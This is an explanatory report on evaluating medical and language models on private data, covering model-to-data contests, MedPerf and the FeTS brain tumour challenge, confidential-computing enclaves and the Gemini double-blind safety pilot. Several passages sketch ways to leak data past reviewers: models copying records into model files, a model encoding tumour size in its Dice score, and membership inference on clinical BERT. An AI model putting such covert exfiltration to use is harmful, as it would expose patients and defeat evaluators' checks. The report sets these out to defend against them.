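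The university avoided this problem in its mortality contest by returning full logs only from runs on synthetic records. The program has not yet had access to real patient data at that stage, so the logs cannot leak any. Ellrott and colleagues recommend the same for any contest that has to return logs. However, a program may run successfully on the synthetic records and then fail on the real ones, and its developers will not learn why.

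Other organisers have allowed limited access to logs. In a later contest on Synapse, a participant asked about failed submissions. The organisers refused to share the logs, in case models had been written to print sensitive information, but replied with the error messages. PUMA, a contest on the Grand Challenge platform, hides detailed logs so that programs can't print the labels of test images. Participants whose program has passed a test on their own computer can ask for the log by email.

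In a DREAM contest on multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, several of the institutions that supplied data might have seen each other as competitors. The organisers therefore specified which summary statistics participants could receive and audited the output.

Suver, Thorogood and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing Code to Data*, rate the privacy protection of model-to-data as "very strong" because only results leave the host. That rating is fair for the mortality contest, which returned only a few scores, but too generous for a contest that returns logs or trained models. They rate the protection of participants' ideas and code as weak. They also note that the host bears the cost of preparing the data and providing the computers, and they recommend the approach only where simpler forms of sharing are inadequate.

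### Trained models that remember patients

A trained model is the hardest output to check because it is large and unreadable. Participants have good reason to want it, since it is the product of their work.

After one training run in the mammography contest, an automatic email offered the team an archive of its trained model for download. If that run had used Kaiser's images, the model could have leaked parts of them. The university returned no trained models, but after the mortality contest it asked the five best teams to have their programs list the features they used and the weight of each. Four succeeded, and the organisers published the ten most important features of each model. Features such as age and blood pressure reveal nothing about a particular patient.

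A longer list of weights could have revealed information about individual patients. Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain rare diagnosis, and that patient died. A model that assigns a weight to every diagnosis will probably give this one a high weight, so anyone who sees the list can guess what happened to the patient. This memorisation is unintended, but some methods store training examples by design. A nearest-neighbour program, for instance, makes its predictions by looking up the most similar patients it has stored.

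A dishonest participant could write a training program that copies patient records into the model file, perhaps encrypted. The host would see a file of numbers, like any other model.

#### Was Anna in the training data?

An attacker can learn something private without extracting a whole record. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This works because a model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on.

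Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model to predict which of its patients will need hospital treatment, and then publishes the model. An insurer knows Anna's age and blood values, and knows that she later went into hospital. It enters her details and looks at the predicted risk. The probability that the model gives her a risk above 0.9 is 60 per cent if her record was in the training data and 20 per cent if it wasn't.

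The insurer sees a risk of 0.95. If it had thought Anna was as likely as not to be a patient of the clinic, it should now put the probability at 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent. It has learned a good deal about whether she has HIV without seeing her record. If the insurer had picked her from a group in which only one person in 100 attends the clinic, the same result would raise the probability from 1 per cent to only about 3 per cent. The danger depends on what the attacker already knows and on what membership reveals. Being in the University of Washington's data shows only that someone was a patient there.

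#### Limiting the influence of one patient

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. Let D be a dataset with Anna and D′ the same dataset without her. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, satisfies the guarantee with strength ε if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

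and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection.

In the example, S is the set of all models that give Anna a risk above 0.9. Without her record, the probability of getting such a model was 20 per cent. With ε = 0.5, the factor e^ε is 1.65, so with her record the probability can be at most 33 per cent, rather than 60. An insurer that starts out 50 per cent sure that her record was used can become at most 62 per cent sure, whatever test it uses on the model.

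The usual way to do this is to cap each patient's influence on every training step and add random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when there are few patients or the model has to learn about rare diseases.

Scores need much less noise. If the score is the share of correct predictions for 10,000 test patients, one patient can change it by at most 0.0001. Adding random errors of typically 0.0002 then gives ε = 0.5 for one run, and hardly anyone would notice them. But the values of ε add up across runs, so nine runs weaken the guarantee to ε = 4.5 unless the host makes the errors nine times as large. An AUROC that depends on few patients needs more noise. The final COVID-19 dataset included only 170 hospitalized patients, so one of them could shift the AUROC by more than 0.005.

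In a contest, the host has to add the noise. This is easy for scores, because the host controls the scoring program. For trained models, the host would also have to control the training procedure, since it can't rely on a participant's container to limit what the model memorizes. But participants enter such contests largely to try out their own training methods. It is simpler to refuse to release the models, as the university did.

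#### Evidence from medical models

One failed attack on a model is weak evidence that it protects patient data, as results for medical language models show. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman et al., 2021) tried simple ways of extracting patients' names and conditions from a model trained on hospital notes and recovered almost nothing useful. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah et al., 2022) attacked the same kind of model by comparing it with a second model that had not seen the notes. This attack distinguished training notes from other notes with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.66 for earlier attacks.

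Models that generate images can leak far more. Dar and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, trained image generators on several sets of medical scans. They classed more than a third of the training images as memorised and about two thirds of the generated images as copies of a patient's scan. Image generators are trained to produce realistic scans, so they are more likely to store details than a program that only outputs a cancer risk. The result matters for hospitals that want to replace real data with generated data. Yan (2022), in *A Model-to-data Approach for Building Accurate Machine Learning Algorithms on EHR Data*, studies synthetic patient records as a complement to model-to-data. If a generator was trained on real patients' data, its synthetic records are another output channel through which that data could leak. The mortality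 contest used a safer method, filling an existing public dataset with common codes.

Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, found that adding enough noise for even a very weak privacy guarantee, with a large ε, stopped attacks that try to reconstruct training images and barely reduced accuracy. A weak guarantee protects much less against membership inference. At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, which rules out practically nothing in Anna's case.

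### The European Health Data Space

European law now makes a similar distinction between what may happen inside a closed system and what may leave it. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, sets rules for reusing health data in research and policy. Each EU country must appoint a health data access body, which issues permits for purposes listed in the regulation, including training, testing and evaluating algorithms.

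Permit holders work in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that admits only authorised people and records what they access. They can download only non-personal data, such as anonymised statistics, and the access body must check each download request. Finland already had a similar law, which Suver and colleagues describe as requiring researchers to process health data in a secure data centre in the country.

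This is less strict than the University of Washington's system in one respect, because researchers in a secure processing environment can look at the records covered by their permit. Suver and colleagues call this "researcher-to-data". The regulation also offers an option closer to model-to-data, the health data request. The applicant asks a question and receives an anonymised statistical answer, without access to the underlying data.

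If the liver contest from the first section took place under these rules, the institute could probably obtain a permit, run the participants' containers in the secure environment and ask to export the scores. An average over 300 patients should normally pass the review, but a raw log would need close reading. A contest as busy as the COVID-19 one would produce about 600 sets of scores, which the access body would have to review one by one unless it agreed on a standard format in advance.

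Trained models would be harder to approve. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain them by querying it. An access body would therefore need evidence from attacks like those above, or a guarantee such as differential privacy, before it released a model.

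Hospitals and access bodies have some time to work out how to do this. The rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029 for most types of data, including electronic patient records, and from March 2031 for some others, such as genomic data.

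## MedPerf and the brain tumour challenge: testing at many hospitals

The University of Washington's contests tested programs on patient data from one institution. The same programs might do worse at a hospital with different patients or equipment. Federated evaluation can test for this by having several hospitals run the same program on their own data and send only the scores to the organiser.

MedPerf is an open-source platform for testing programs at many hospitals. Its developer, MLCommons, is a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that also runs speed tests for AI hardware. MedPerf's first large trial was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge of 2022, in which 32 institutions on six continents tested 41 programs.

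### From registration to released scores

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, divide the work between a benchmark committee (the organiser), model owners (the participants) and data owners, who are usually hospitals. A platform provider such as MLCommons runs the central server. A test proceeds as follows:

1. The committee registers three containers. One prepares the data, one holds a sample model and one calculates the scores. A MedPerf administrator has to approve the test.
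2. Each model owner uploads a container to an online store such as Docker Hub and registers it with the server. The model has to pass a compatibility test, and the committee has to accept it.
3. Each hospital runs the preparation container, which converts its scans to a common format, looks for damaged files and calculates summary statistics. Hospital staff label the scans and register the dataset, which the committee also has to accept.
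4. MedPerf's software at the hospital downloads the models and checks that nobody has altered them. Staff approve each model before it runs.
5. The model makes its predictions, and the scoring container compares them with the hospital's labels.
6. Staff look at the results and decide whether to upload them.
7. The server combines the scores from all hospitals, and the committee releases them under its own rules.

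Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), in *MedPerf*, the first description of the platform, also required that new code run in a sandbox.

The server receives much less than the organisers of most contests do.

| Item | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Scans, labels and predictions | Stay at the hospital |
| Model containers | Online store, then every hospital; the server holds only instructions for finding and checking them |
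| Hash and summary statistics of the dataset | Server, once the hospital agrees |
| Scores | Server, once the hospital agrees |
| Log files | Stay at the hospital, unless staff email them to get help |

The last row is a gap in the scheme, because logs can contain patient data, as the DREAM organisers knew.

RANO, a group of specialists who assess brain tumour treatments, uses MedPerf for a follow-up study on scans taken after treatment. Its guide, *Running Evaluation (Web User Interface)*, shows how much work this takes at each hospital. A hospital with 50 patients, each scanned twice, needs about ten hours for the compatibility test and another 33 for the remaining models. Staff must then submit each model's results separately. The guide tells them to click "Yes" at each prompt but doesn't explain what to check first, and their approval is a weak safeguard if they don't know what a suspicious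 result looks like.

### Forty-one models in 32 institutions

Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results of the FeTS challenge in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The patients had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour from which half of patients die within about eight months. Each program had to outline three regions on MRI scans: the whole tumour with the swelling around it, the core that surgeons usually remove, and the part that appears bright after an injection of contrast agent.

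Only five teams submitted valid entries for this task, so the organisers added 36 models from BraTS 2021, an earlier contest with the same training scans. The test data covered 2,625 patients, more than four times as many as in BraTS. Of the 32 institutions, 24 had contributed no training scans.

(A separate task dealt with federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together. The organisers simulated the hospitals on a single machine. Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025), in *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, return to that subject.)

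Before any hospital received a model, the organisers ran it on a few training scans in an isolated cloud system at the German Cancer Research Center and measured its memory use and running time. They also converted it to a second container format, because some hospitals' IT departments didn't allow Docker, the most common one.

#### How the ranking worked

The main measure was the Dice score. If Y is the set of points the experts marked as tumour and Ŷ the set the program marked, then

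Dice = 2|Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|).

If both sets contain 1,000 points and share 900 of them, the score is 0.9. A perfect outline scores 1. The other measure was the distance between the two outlines, ignoring the 5 per cent of points that were furthest apart.

At each hospital, the organisers ranked the models on every patient, for each of the three regions and both measures. They averaged these ranks over the hospital's patients, which gave each model six average ranks per hospital. The final ranking averaged these across all hospitals, so every hospital counted equally, whatever its size.

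Giving each hospital equal weight can change the winner. Say one hospital has 400 patients and two others have 20 each. A model that comes first at both small hospitals beats one that comes first at the large hospital, even though the large hospital has 400 of the 440 patients. Zenk and colleagues chose equal weights because they wanted to know whether a model works in many different places, and weighting by number of patients would mostly have measured performance at the largest hospitals.

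#### Where the models failed

The best model did well at most institutions, with a median Dice score usually above 0.9, while two experts who outline the same tumour agree with a score of about 0.83. But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, mostly on the tumour core and the contrast-enhanced part. The leading models had similar scores within any one hospital, but their scores varied much more between hospitals. A hospital that wants to buy such a program may therefore learn more from testing it on its own patients than from the exact ranking of the leading models.

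Models failed badly on some scans, even at institutions that had supplied training data. On one scan, the best model marked traces of a different illness as swelling around the tumour. Zenk and colleagues could examine such failures only in scans they held centrally. For most other scans, they had neither the images nor details of the patients and scanners, so they often couldn't find out why a model had failed.

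The older models also beat the new ones. In a combined ranking, the best three of the five official entries came seventh, eighth and ninth. The point of the task was to adapt methods to differences between hospitals, but only one of the five teams had done this, and it came ninth.

#### Weeks of setting up

Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, an institution with an average number of patients needed about three days. Getting the software to work took several weeks, because the organisers had to solve each hospital's problems by email and video call, often working from log files.

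Five institutions ran only some of the models because many of the converted BraTS models didn't work with their graphics processors. The official entries, for which the organisers had recommended a standard base container, ran everywhere. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking because too many results were missing. Otherwise a model could have gained an advantage by crashing at a hospital where the other models did badly.

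If every hospital must be able to run every model, time and memory limits must suit the hospital with the weakest computer, which restricts how large a model can be. Dropping that hospital would allow larger models, but the test would then include fewer hospitals that can't afford new equipment.

### A copy of the model in every hospital

A company that enters a test like FeTS has to trust 32 institutions and whoever runs the online store with its program, whereas in NIST's tests it has to trust one government agency. If each institution had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the program, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be more than one in four.

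Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that sending models to hospitals puts the models at risk. They left protection to the model owners and planned to improve it in later versions of MedPerf. MedPerf's standard terms can forbid hospitals from reverse engineering a model, but a company could enforce this only if it discovered the violation.

FeTS provides little evidence about whether companies would accept this. Its models were open and the organisers kept them in a shared place, whereas a company with a secret product would have more to lose.

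### Scores from data nobody else can see

Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* that evaluating a model is trivial when one server holds all the test data. It becomes hard when the data's owners keep it private. The organiser then receives a score such as 0.87 and can't tell whether it reflects the model, the labels or a mistake at the hospital.

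#### Wrong labels

After the challenge, 16 institutions were able to share data on 1,201 patients. One of the organisers inspected the labels and found major errors in 125 cases, or 10.4 per cent. Some outlines were empty or very inaccurate, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the labels marked blood as contrast-enhanced tumour.

Removing the 125 cases didn't change the results significantly, but this is limited reassurance because the training data contained the same confusion between blood and tumour. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour scores well at a hospital whose labels contain the same mistake. The organisers could also inspect fewer than half of the test cases. If the rest had the same error rate, roughly 150 more had seriously wrong labels.

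The way the hospitals produced their labels may also have favoured some models. To save time, experts at the FeTS sites corrected outlines drawn by a combination of three older programs, one of which used a method called nnU-Net. Seven of the nine best models in the combined ranking also used nnU-Net. nnU-Net may be the better method, but when an expert leaves a doubtful edge where the software drew it, models that draw edges the same way gain an advantage. That advantage could also help explain why the best model agreed with the labels more closely than experts usually agree with each other.

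#### Altered results

The hospital controls the computer that calculates the scores, so an employee could edit the results file before uploading it. An employee could also leave out difficult patients before registering the dataset. The registered hash wouldn't reveal the missing patients or prove that the scores came from the registered data.

Zenk and colleagues report no such manipulation, and most hospitals have no reason to attempt it. But MedPerf allows one organisation to be both data owner and model owner, so a hospital could test its own model against its rivals. Equal weighting limits the damage. With 28 institutions in the ranking and five official entries, a hospital that moved its favourite from last place to first in all six of its lists would improve that model's average place by 4/28, or 0.14, which would matter only in a close contest.

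Staff see a score before they decide whether to upload it, so a hospital can withhold an embarrassing result, which is simpler than falsifying one. The committee could discourage this by publishing which results are missing.

An organiser can also make spot checks. If a hospital can share some data afterwards, as 16 institutions could here, the organiser can rerun the models on that data and compare the scores. It could instead enter the same model twice under different names, as Singh and colleagues did on Chatbot Arena, and send both copies to every hospital. If a hospital returned different scores for the two copies, that would point to tampering or a faulty installation.

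#### Scores that describe one patient

A score from a small hospital may be based on very few patients. The FeTS ranking even required separate scores for each patient, and one published chart has a dot for every test case.

An honest model's Dice score reveals little about a patient, but a dishonest model could turn it into a measurement. Suppose the model marks the entire brain as tumour, and the brain occupies 1.4 million cubic millimetres. All of the real tumour then lies inside the marked area, so the formula becomes

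Dice = 2|Y| / (|Y| + 1,400,000).

A score of 0.05 means that the tumour measures about 36 millilitres. Hospital staff would see only that the model had done badly. The organisers' trial run would expose a model that always encoded tumour size in its score, but might miss one that did so only on certain scans.

Publishing averages helps keep individual patients' scores private, unless the hospital updates the averages. If 20 patients have an average score of 0.90 and the average falls to 0.89 when one more patient joins, the new patient's score is 21 × 0.89 − 20 × 0.90 = 0.69.

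Adding random noise to scores works well for large datasets but is of little use for a hospital with only 20 patients. One patient can change such a hospital's average Dice score by up to 0.05, so the guarantee of ε = 0.5 from the previous section would require noise of about 0.1, far more than the difference between the leading models. A committee could instead exclude results from hospitals with fewer than, say, 20 patients, or combine results from several hospitals before publishing them. Either rule makes it harder to see how models perform in small hospitals.

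### Remedies for bad data

Hospitals have already tried some simple remedies. Zenk and colleagues found that a good model can help locate wrong labels. They sorted the test cases by how well the winning BraTS 2021 model agreed with the labels, and the lowest fifth contained 54.4 per cent of the cases with major errors. A hospital can do this without sharing its scans, then ask its radiologists to recheck that fifth. The method won't find errors that the model also makes, such as when both the model and the radiologist mistake blood for tumour.

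The follow-up study, which 51 institutions had joined by August 2024, also has labels of uneven quality. MLCommons was then considering several solutions, including having a central group of experts label the scans at all the hospitals remotely. That would make the labels more consistent, but the experts would have to see the patients' scans, which some hospitals may not allow.

MLCommons (2026) has also replaced the single preparation container with a chain of smaller ones. Previously, hospitals sometimes supplied the wrong type of data or misunderstood the instructions, and couldn't easily resume after an error. Now they can restart from the step that failed, and the software waits until a person has reviewed each tumour outline. The server receives regular progress reports, so the committee can see which hospitals need help. The follow-up study is using this system, but MLCommons gives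 no figures on whether it has reduced errors.

### Remedies for altered scores

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025) proposes that each hospital send such a proof along with its score. The server can then check that the hospital calculated the score correctly without running the model again, and it ignores any score whose proof fails.

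*ZKP-FedEval* (2025) would also address the privacy problem and reveal even less, because a hospital proves only that its model's error is below a threshold. But one yes/no answer per hospital is not enough to rank 41 models, and every additional threshold reveals a little more.

FeTS used neither method. Even a valid proof would show only that a hospital had applied the right calculation to some set of data. The hospital could still have used wrong labels or chosen only its easiest patients.

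MLCommons has worked with Intel and the University of Notre Dame on a different approach that uses smart contracts, which are programs that enforce agreed rules automatically. According to MLCommons, the hospital writes its conditions into a contract and places its dataset in an enclave, on its own premises or in the cloud. When someone asks to test a model, the contract and the enclave first check that neither has been tampered with. The test then runs inside the enclave, where hospital staff can't easily alter the result.

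The partners built a proof of concept, which MLCommons considers a success. It showed that MedPerf can work with such contracts, but MLCommons does not describe any trial with hospitals or any attempt to break the system.

Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*. A hospital would write its rules as code, for instance that two named people must sign and that the data may be opened only inside an enclave. A "policy engine" would check the evidence that the rules had been met and issue a digital permit, and a separate "guardian" program would release the data only to someone with a valid permit. The hospital could then change its rules without reinstalling the guardian. The paper works through two examples but reports no test or deployment.

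Such a system can verify a signature or the type of computer, but someone still has to look at the scan to check that a radiologist outlined the tumour correctly.

Enclaves are the most developed of these technical protections. IT Brief New Zealand reports that MedPerf now runs tests in enclaves on Google's cloud, including tests on brain scans from the FeTS project.

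## MedPerf and Gemini in 2026: tests inside sealed hardware

In every closed system so far, from TIRA to the University of Washington's servers, whoever ran the computer could read what was on it. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before working with it. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* calls this the "data-in-use" challenge. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out that when a language model runs on someone else's computer, the operator can read the user's prompts, the model's answers and the model itself.

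An enclave closes most of this gap. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the computer's owner can run a program without being able to read or alter it. In summer 2026, MLCommons and Google announced that they were using enclaves to test programs on brain scans. Two outside evaluators used enclaves to test a Google language model with questions that Google was not supposed to see.

### From an empty machine to a score

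Suppose the hospital and the company from the liver contest rent a cloud computer with an enclave. They agree on a short open-source program, here called the referee. It runs the company's software on the hospital's scans and releases only the number of tumours found and the number of false alarms. Based on the description by Trask and colleagues, the test could go like this:

1. The enclave starts, and the processor creates a random key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The key never leaves the chip.
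2. The machine measures its software. Each layer, from the firmware through the operating system to the referee, computes the hash of the next layer before starting it.
3. The processor puts these measurements in a report and signs it. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone check that the chip is genuine. Producing this signed report is called attestation.
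4. The hospital and the company each compare the measurements with the values they expect. If any value differs, they send nothing.
5. If all the values match, each side sends the key to its encrypted files. It locks this key with a public key that the enclave has just generated and included in the report, so only this enclave can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the scans and the company's software, runs the test, sends out the two numbers and shuts down. The processor destroys the memory key.

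In step 3, each side also sends a new random number that the report must include. Otherwise the cloud operator could reply with an old report from a machine that has since changed.

A common way to combine the measurements is to hash each layer together with the previous result:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ Lᵢ).

Here H is the hash function, Lᵢ is layer *i* of the software, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Changing one character in the operating system changes the hash for that layer and every later layer, so the final hash depends on the whole stack.

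The hospital also has to know which hash to expect. The referee's developers therefore publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. Without this, the hospital could tell that the enclave was running the same software as yesterday, but not what that software did. A hospital without programmers can leave the check to someone it trusts, and one honest checker who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

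### Code that the other side can't read

The cloud operator sees only encrypted memory. The hospital and the company see only the two numbers, because the enclave's operating system has no remote login, keyboard or screen. But the hospital can read the referee's code and not the company's software, which might be written to copy the scans and send them out.

The referee could run the company's software in a sandbox inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose a further check, in which the company discloses most of its code and blacks out the parts that contain trade secrets. A tool called syft-restrict verifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions perform operations such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of them can open a network connection. This is feasible because an AI model consists largely of such simple operations. The evaluator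 can black out parts of its own test code in the same way.

The approved list can't stop hidden code from smuggling data into the permitted output, as programs could do with logs in the DREAM challenges. In the liver contest, the output can carry only about 13 bits, because the number of tumours found has 31 possible values and the number of false alarms has 271.

### Brain scans in Google's cloud

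MedPerf normally sends every model to every hospital, where staff could copy it. In the new version, the models process the scans inside an enclave on Google's cloud. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), neither Google, the hospitals nor other participants can view the patient data or the model code during a test. The system releases the scans only after proving that approved code is running on the right hardware.

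The enclave spans two chips because medical image models run mainly on graphics processors. Intel's TDX protects the part on the main processor, and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 protects the part on the graphics processor. The connection between them also needs protection, since the scans would otherwise cross it in readable form. An earlier MedPerf proof of concept used Intel's older SGX enclaves. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) explain in *TRUCE* that enclaves used to have too little memory for large models, and that graphics processors with a confidential mode have removed this limit.

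The change most helps companies that keep their models secret. It also helps hospitals without a suitable graphics processor, because they no longer have to run the models themselves.

In return, the scans leave the hospital, as they did in VISCERAL, but encrypted. A hospital could take part if it trusts the enclave and has promised patients only that no outsider will see their scans.

Mitchell reports that one model in the brain tumour project was 95 per cent accurate at one institution and 63 per cent accurate at another. As in the original challenge, an organiser who can't look at the scans will find such a gap hard to explain.

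Mitchell's article doesn't give the number of hospitals, scans or models, or mention any company that has entered a secret product. In it, the radiologist Yury Velichko of Northwestern University praises Google's cloud in the context of federated learning rather than testing finished models. The announcement shows that the system runs, but provides little evidence on whether hospitals' lawyers and commercial developers will accept it.

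### Testing Gemini with unreleased prompts

The evaluator and the developer of a commercial language model each have information to keep private, as the hospital and the company do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model just to keep a test secret.

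OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, first tried enclaves for this purpose in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a rehearsal in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

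In August 2026 OpenMined and its partners announced the first such test in which both sides had real secrets. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described on release as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

| Organisation | Role in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the model |
| Google Cloud | Supplied the computer, the enclave's operating system and the service that verified the attestation |
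| OpenMined | Supplied PySyft, the software with which the parties submit and approve code |
| MLCommons | Supplied unreleased prompts from its safety test AILuminate |
| AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI audits | Ran the first test and graded the answers |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context |

In PySyft, each party can first upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The other party uses it to write and test its code. Both then upload the real files and review each other's code, parts of which may be blacked out. The enclave runs nothing until both parties approve. The party that rents the computer can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.

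AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran on a single machine with one H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff graded them.

The enclave in this test therefore released complete answers instead of a single score, but only to AVERI. AVERI learns little about Gemini from these answers that a paying customer couldn't find out. The same arrangement would be dangerous if the hospital's scans were the secret and the company received the full output.

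#### What the pilot left out

Nobody has published a safety score for Gemini from these tests. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures. The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues doesn't state how many prompts the evaluators used, how long the runs took or what they cost. The pilot shows that two organisations can complete such a test, but readers can't tell from it how safe the model is or whether a full-sized test would be affordable.

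Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review, rather than computing time, as the main obstacle. In the 2024 rehearsal, with everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or 4 per cent. Repeating this for each of the 41 models in the brain tumour challenge would take about 19 hours of joint calls, though participants could save most of that time by approving one standard test program. The process will have to become quicker if outside audits become routine. MINT Research notes that Illinois will require large AI developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028.

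The technical report names three shortcomings:

- AVERI could not have all the code checked. Parts of Gemini's software use Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected values, and outsiders have validated the build process.
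- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google supplied the model, the computer and the verification. The enclave was supposed to hide the prompts from Google, but AVERI had to rely on Google for evidence that it did. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is true only if the parts of Google's system that AVERI couldn't check worked as described. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and being caught would have harmed it far more than a better result for a small model would have helped it.

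The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles better, although it had no secrets to protect. Anthropic supplied the stand-in model, Microsoft the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA the attestation services. Google could have come closer to this separation by letting another company verify the attestation. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers in fields such as healthcare may require third-party attestation. It also describes a more open arrangement with Apple, whose private AI service runs partly on Google's enclaves, with jointly developed open-source software on the host machines.

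AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. This is a much weaker tie than OpenAI had to FrontierMath, which it sponsored and whose questions it owned.

### The chip, the cloud, the code and the output

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud operator could break an enclave's security guarantees only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. Users have to trust the manufacturer anyway, because it issues the certificates for the signing keys and wrote the chip's lowest layer of software, which nobody else can inspect. This layer is the same for every customer, so an operator can't easily use it to spy on a particular hospital.

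However, attacks that academic researchers presented in autumn 2025 showed that an operator may not need the manufacturer's help. The attacks, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, targeted Intel's and AMD's enclaves. All of them required physical access to the computer, but the equipment was cheap. TEE.fail affected Intel TDX, the technology in both 2026 projects, and obtained keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave, and the hospital would then send its decryption key to a computer whose owner can read everything. The TEE.fail researchers showed that their attack also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's graphics chips.

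Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers or other users of the same cloud, but less reassuring for someone who wants to hide data from the cloud operator, who has physical access to every machine. The 2025 attacks show that Trask and colleagues overstated the protection when they wrote that an operator who inspected the memory chips still could not recover the data. In practice, users also have to trust the guards, cameras and access rules in the operator's data centres.

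The MedPerf tests and the Gemini pilot both relied on Google's data centres. Google had less reason to look at the brain scans in the MedPerf tests than at the test data in the pilot, because in the pilot it also owned the model being tested.

Earlier enclaves had flaws that attackers could exploit without touching the hardware. Manufacturers fixed many of these flaws with updates. An attestation report shows which version a chip is running, so a hospital can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes. A mistake in any other layer of software, from the operating system to the referee, can also expose the data, and attestation does not rule this out because it only confirms that the agreed code is running.

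Even if the chip and the code are sound, the agreed output may reveal too much. This risk is harder to control when evaluators want to look inside a model instead of just reading its answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, is working with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a system that lets auditors record a model's internal activity and intervene in it, but restricts and monitors what they can export.

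Recording a model's internal values produces far more data than recording its written answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models work with, takes up about 4 kilobytes. If one layer of a model has 4,096 internal values per token, at two bytes each, recording that layer for the same answer produces about 8 megabytes, or 2,000 times as much. The recording also reveals far more about how the model works.

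### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the loss of computing speed at less than 5 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), an independent test of the same type of hardware, found that two language models produced 17.7 and 21.1 per cent fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. At those rates, a test takes 22 to 27 per cent longer.

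Rajore and colleagues measured slowdowns ranging from 1 per cent for a language model with seven billion parameters to 18 per cent for a much smaller one. They timed only ten samples per model, so these figures are rough. The H100 study recommends measuring each model at full load instead of assuming a fixed percentage. The slowdown may be smaller on newer hardware, since the study of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reports that changes to software and settings removed most of it.

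Running a test in an enclave without a graphics processor costs much more than an ordinary run on one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud that cost 21.7 times as much as an ordinary run on a graphics processor and 2.2 times as much as one on a main processor. Most of the extra cost therefore came from the missing graphics processor, which alone accounts for a factor of about ten (21.7 ÷ 2.2).

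Unlike the Gemini pilot, the prototype publishes the signed results in a public registry, where anyone can check that a score came from the stated model, test program and dataset. An organiser could use this to prove a ranking to outsiders without publishing the test questions.

### Cryptography without a sealed chip

TRUCE, the system Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, lets a model's owner and a test's owner choose among five arrangements, depending on whom they trust.

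| Arrangement | Who or what has to be trusted |
|---|---|
| The test's owner sends questions to the model's owner | The model's owner, not to keep or train on them |
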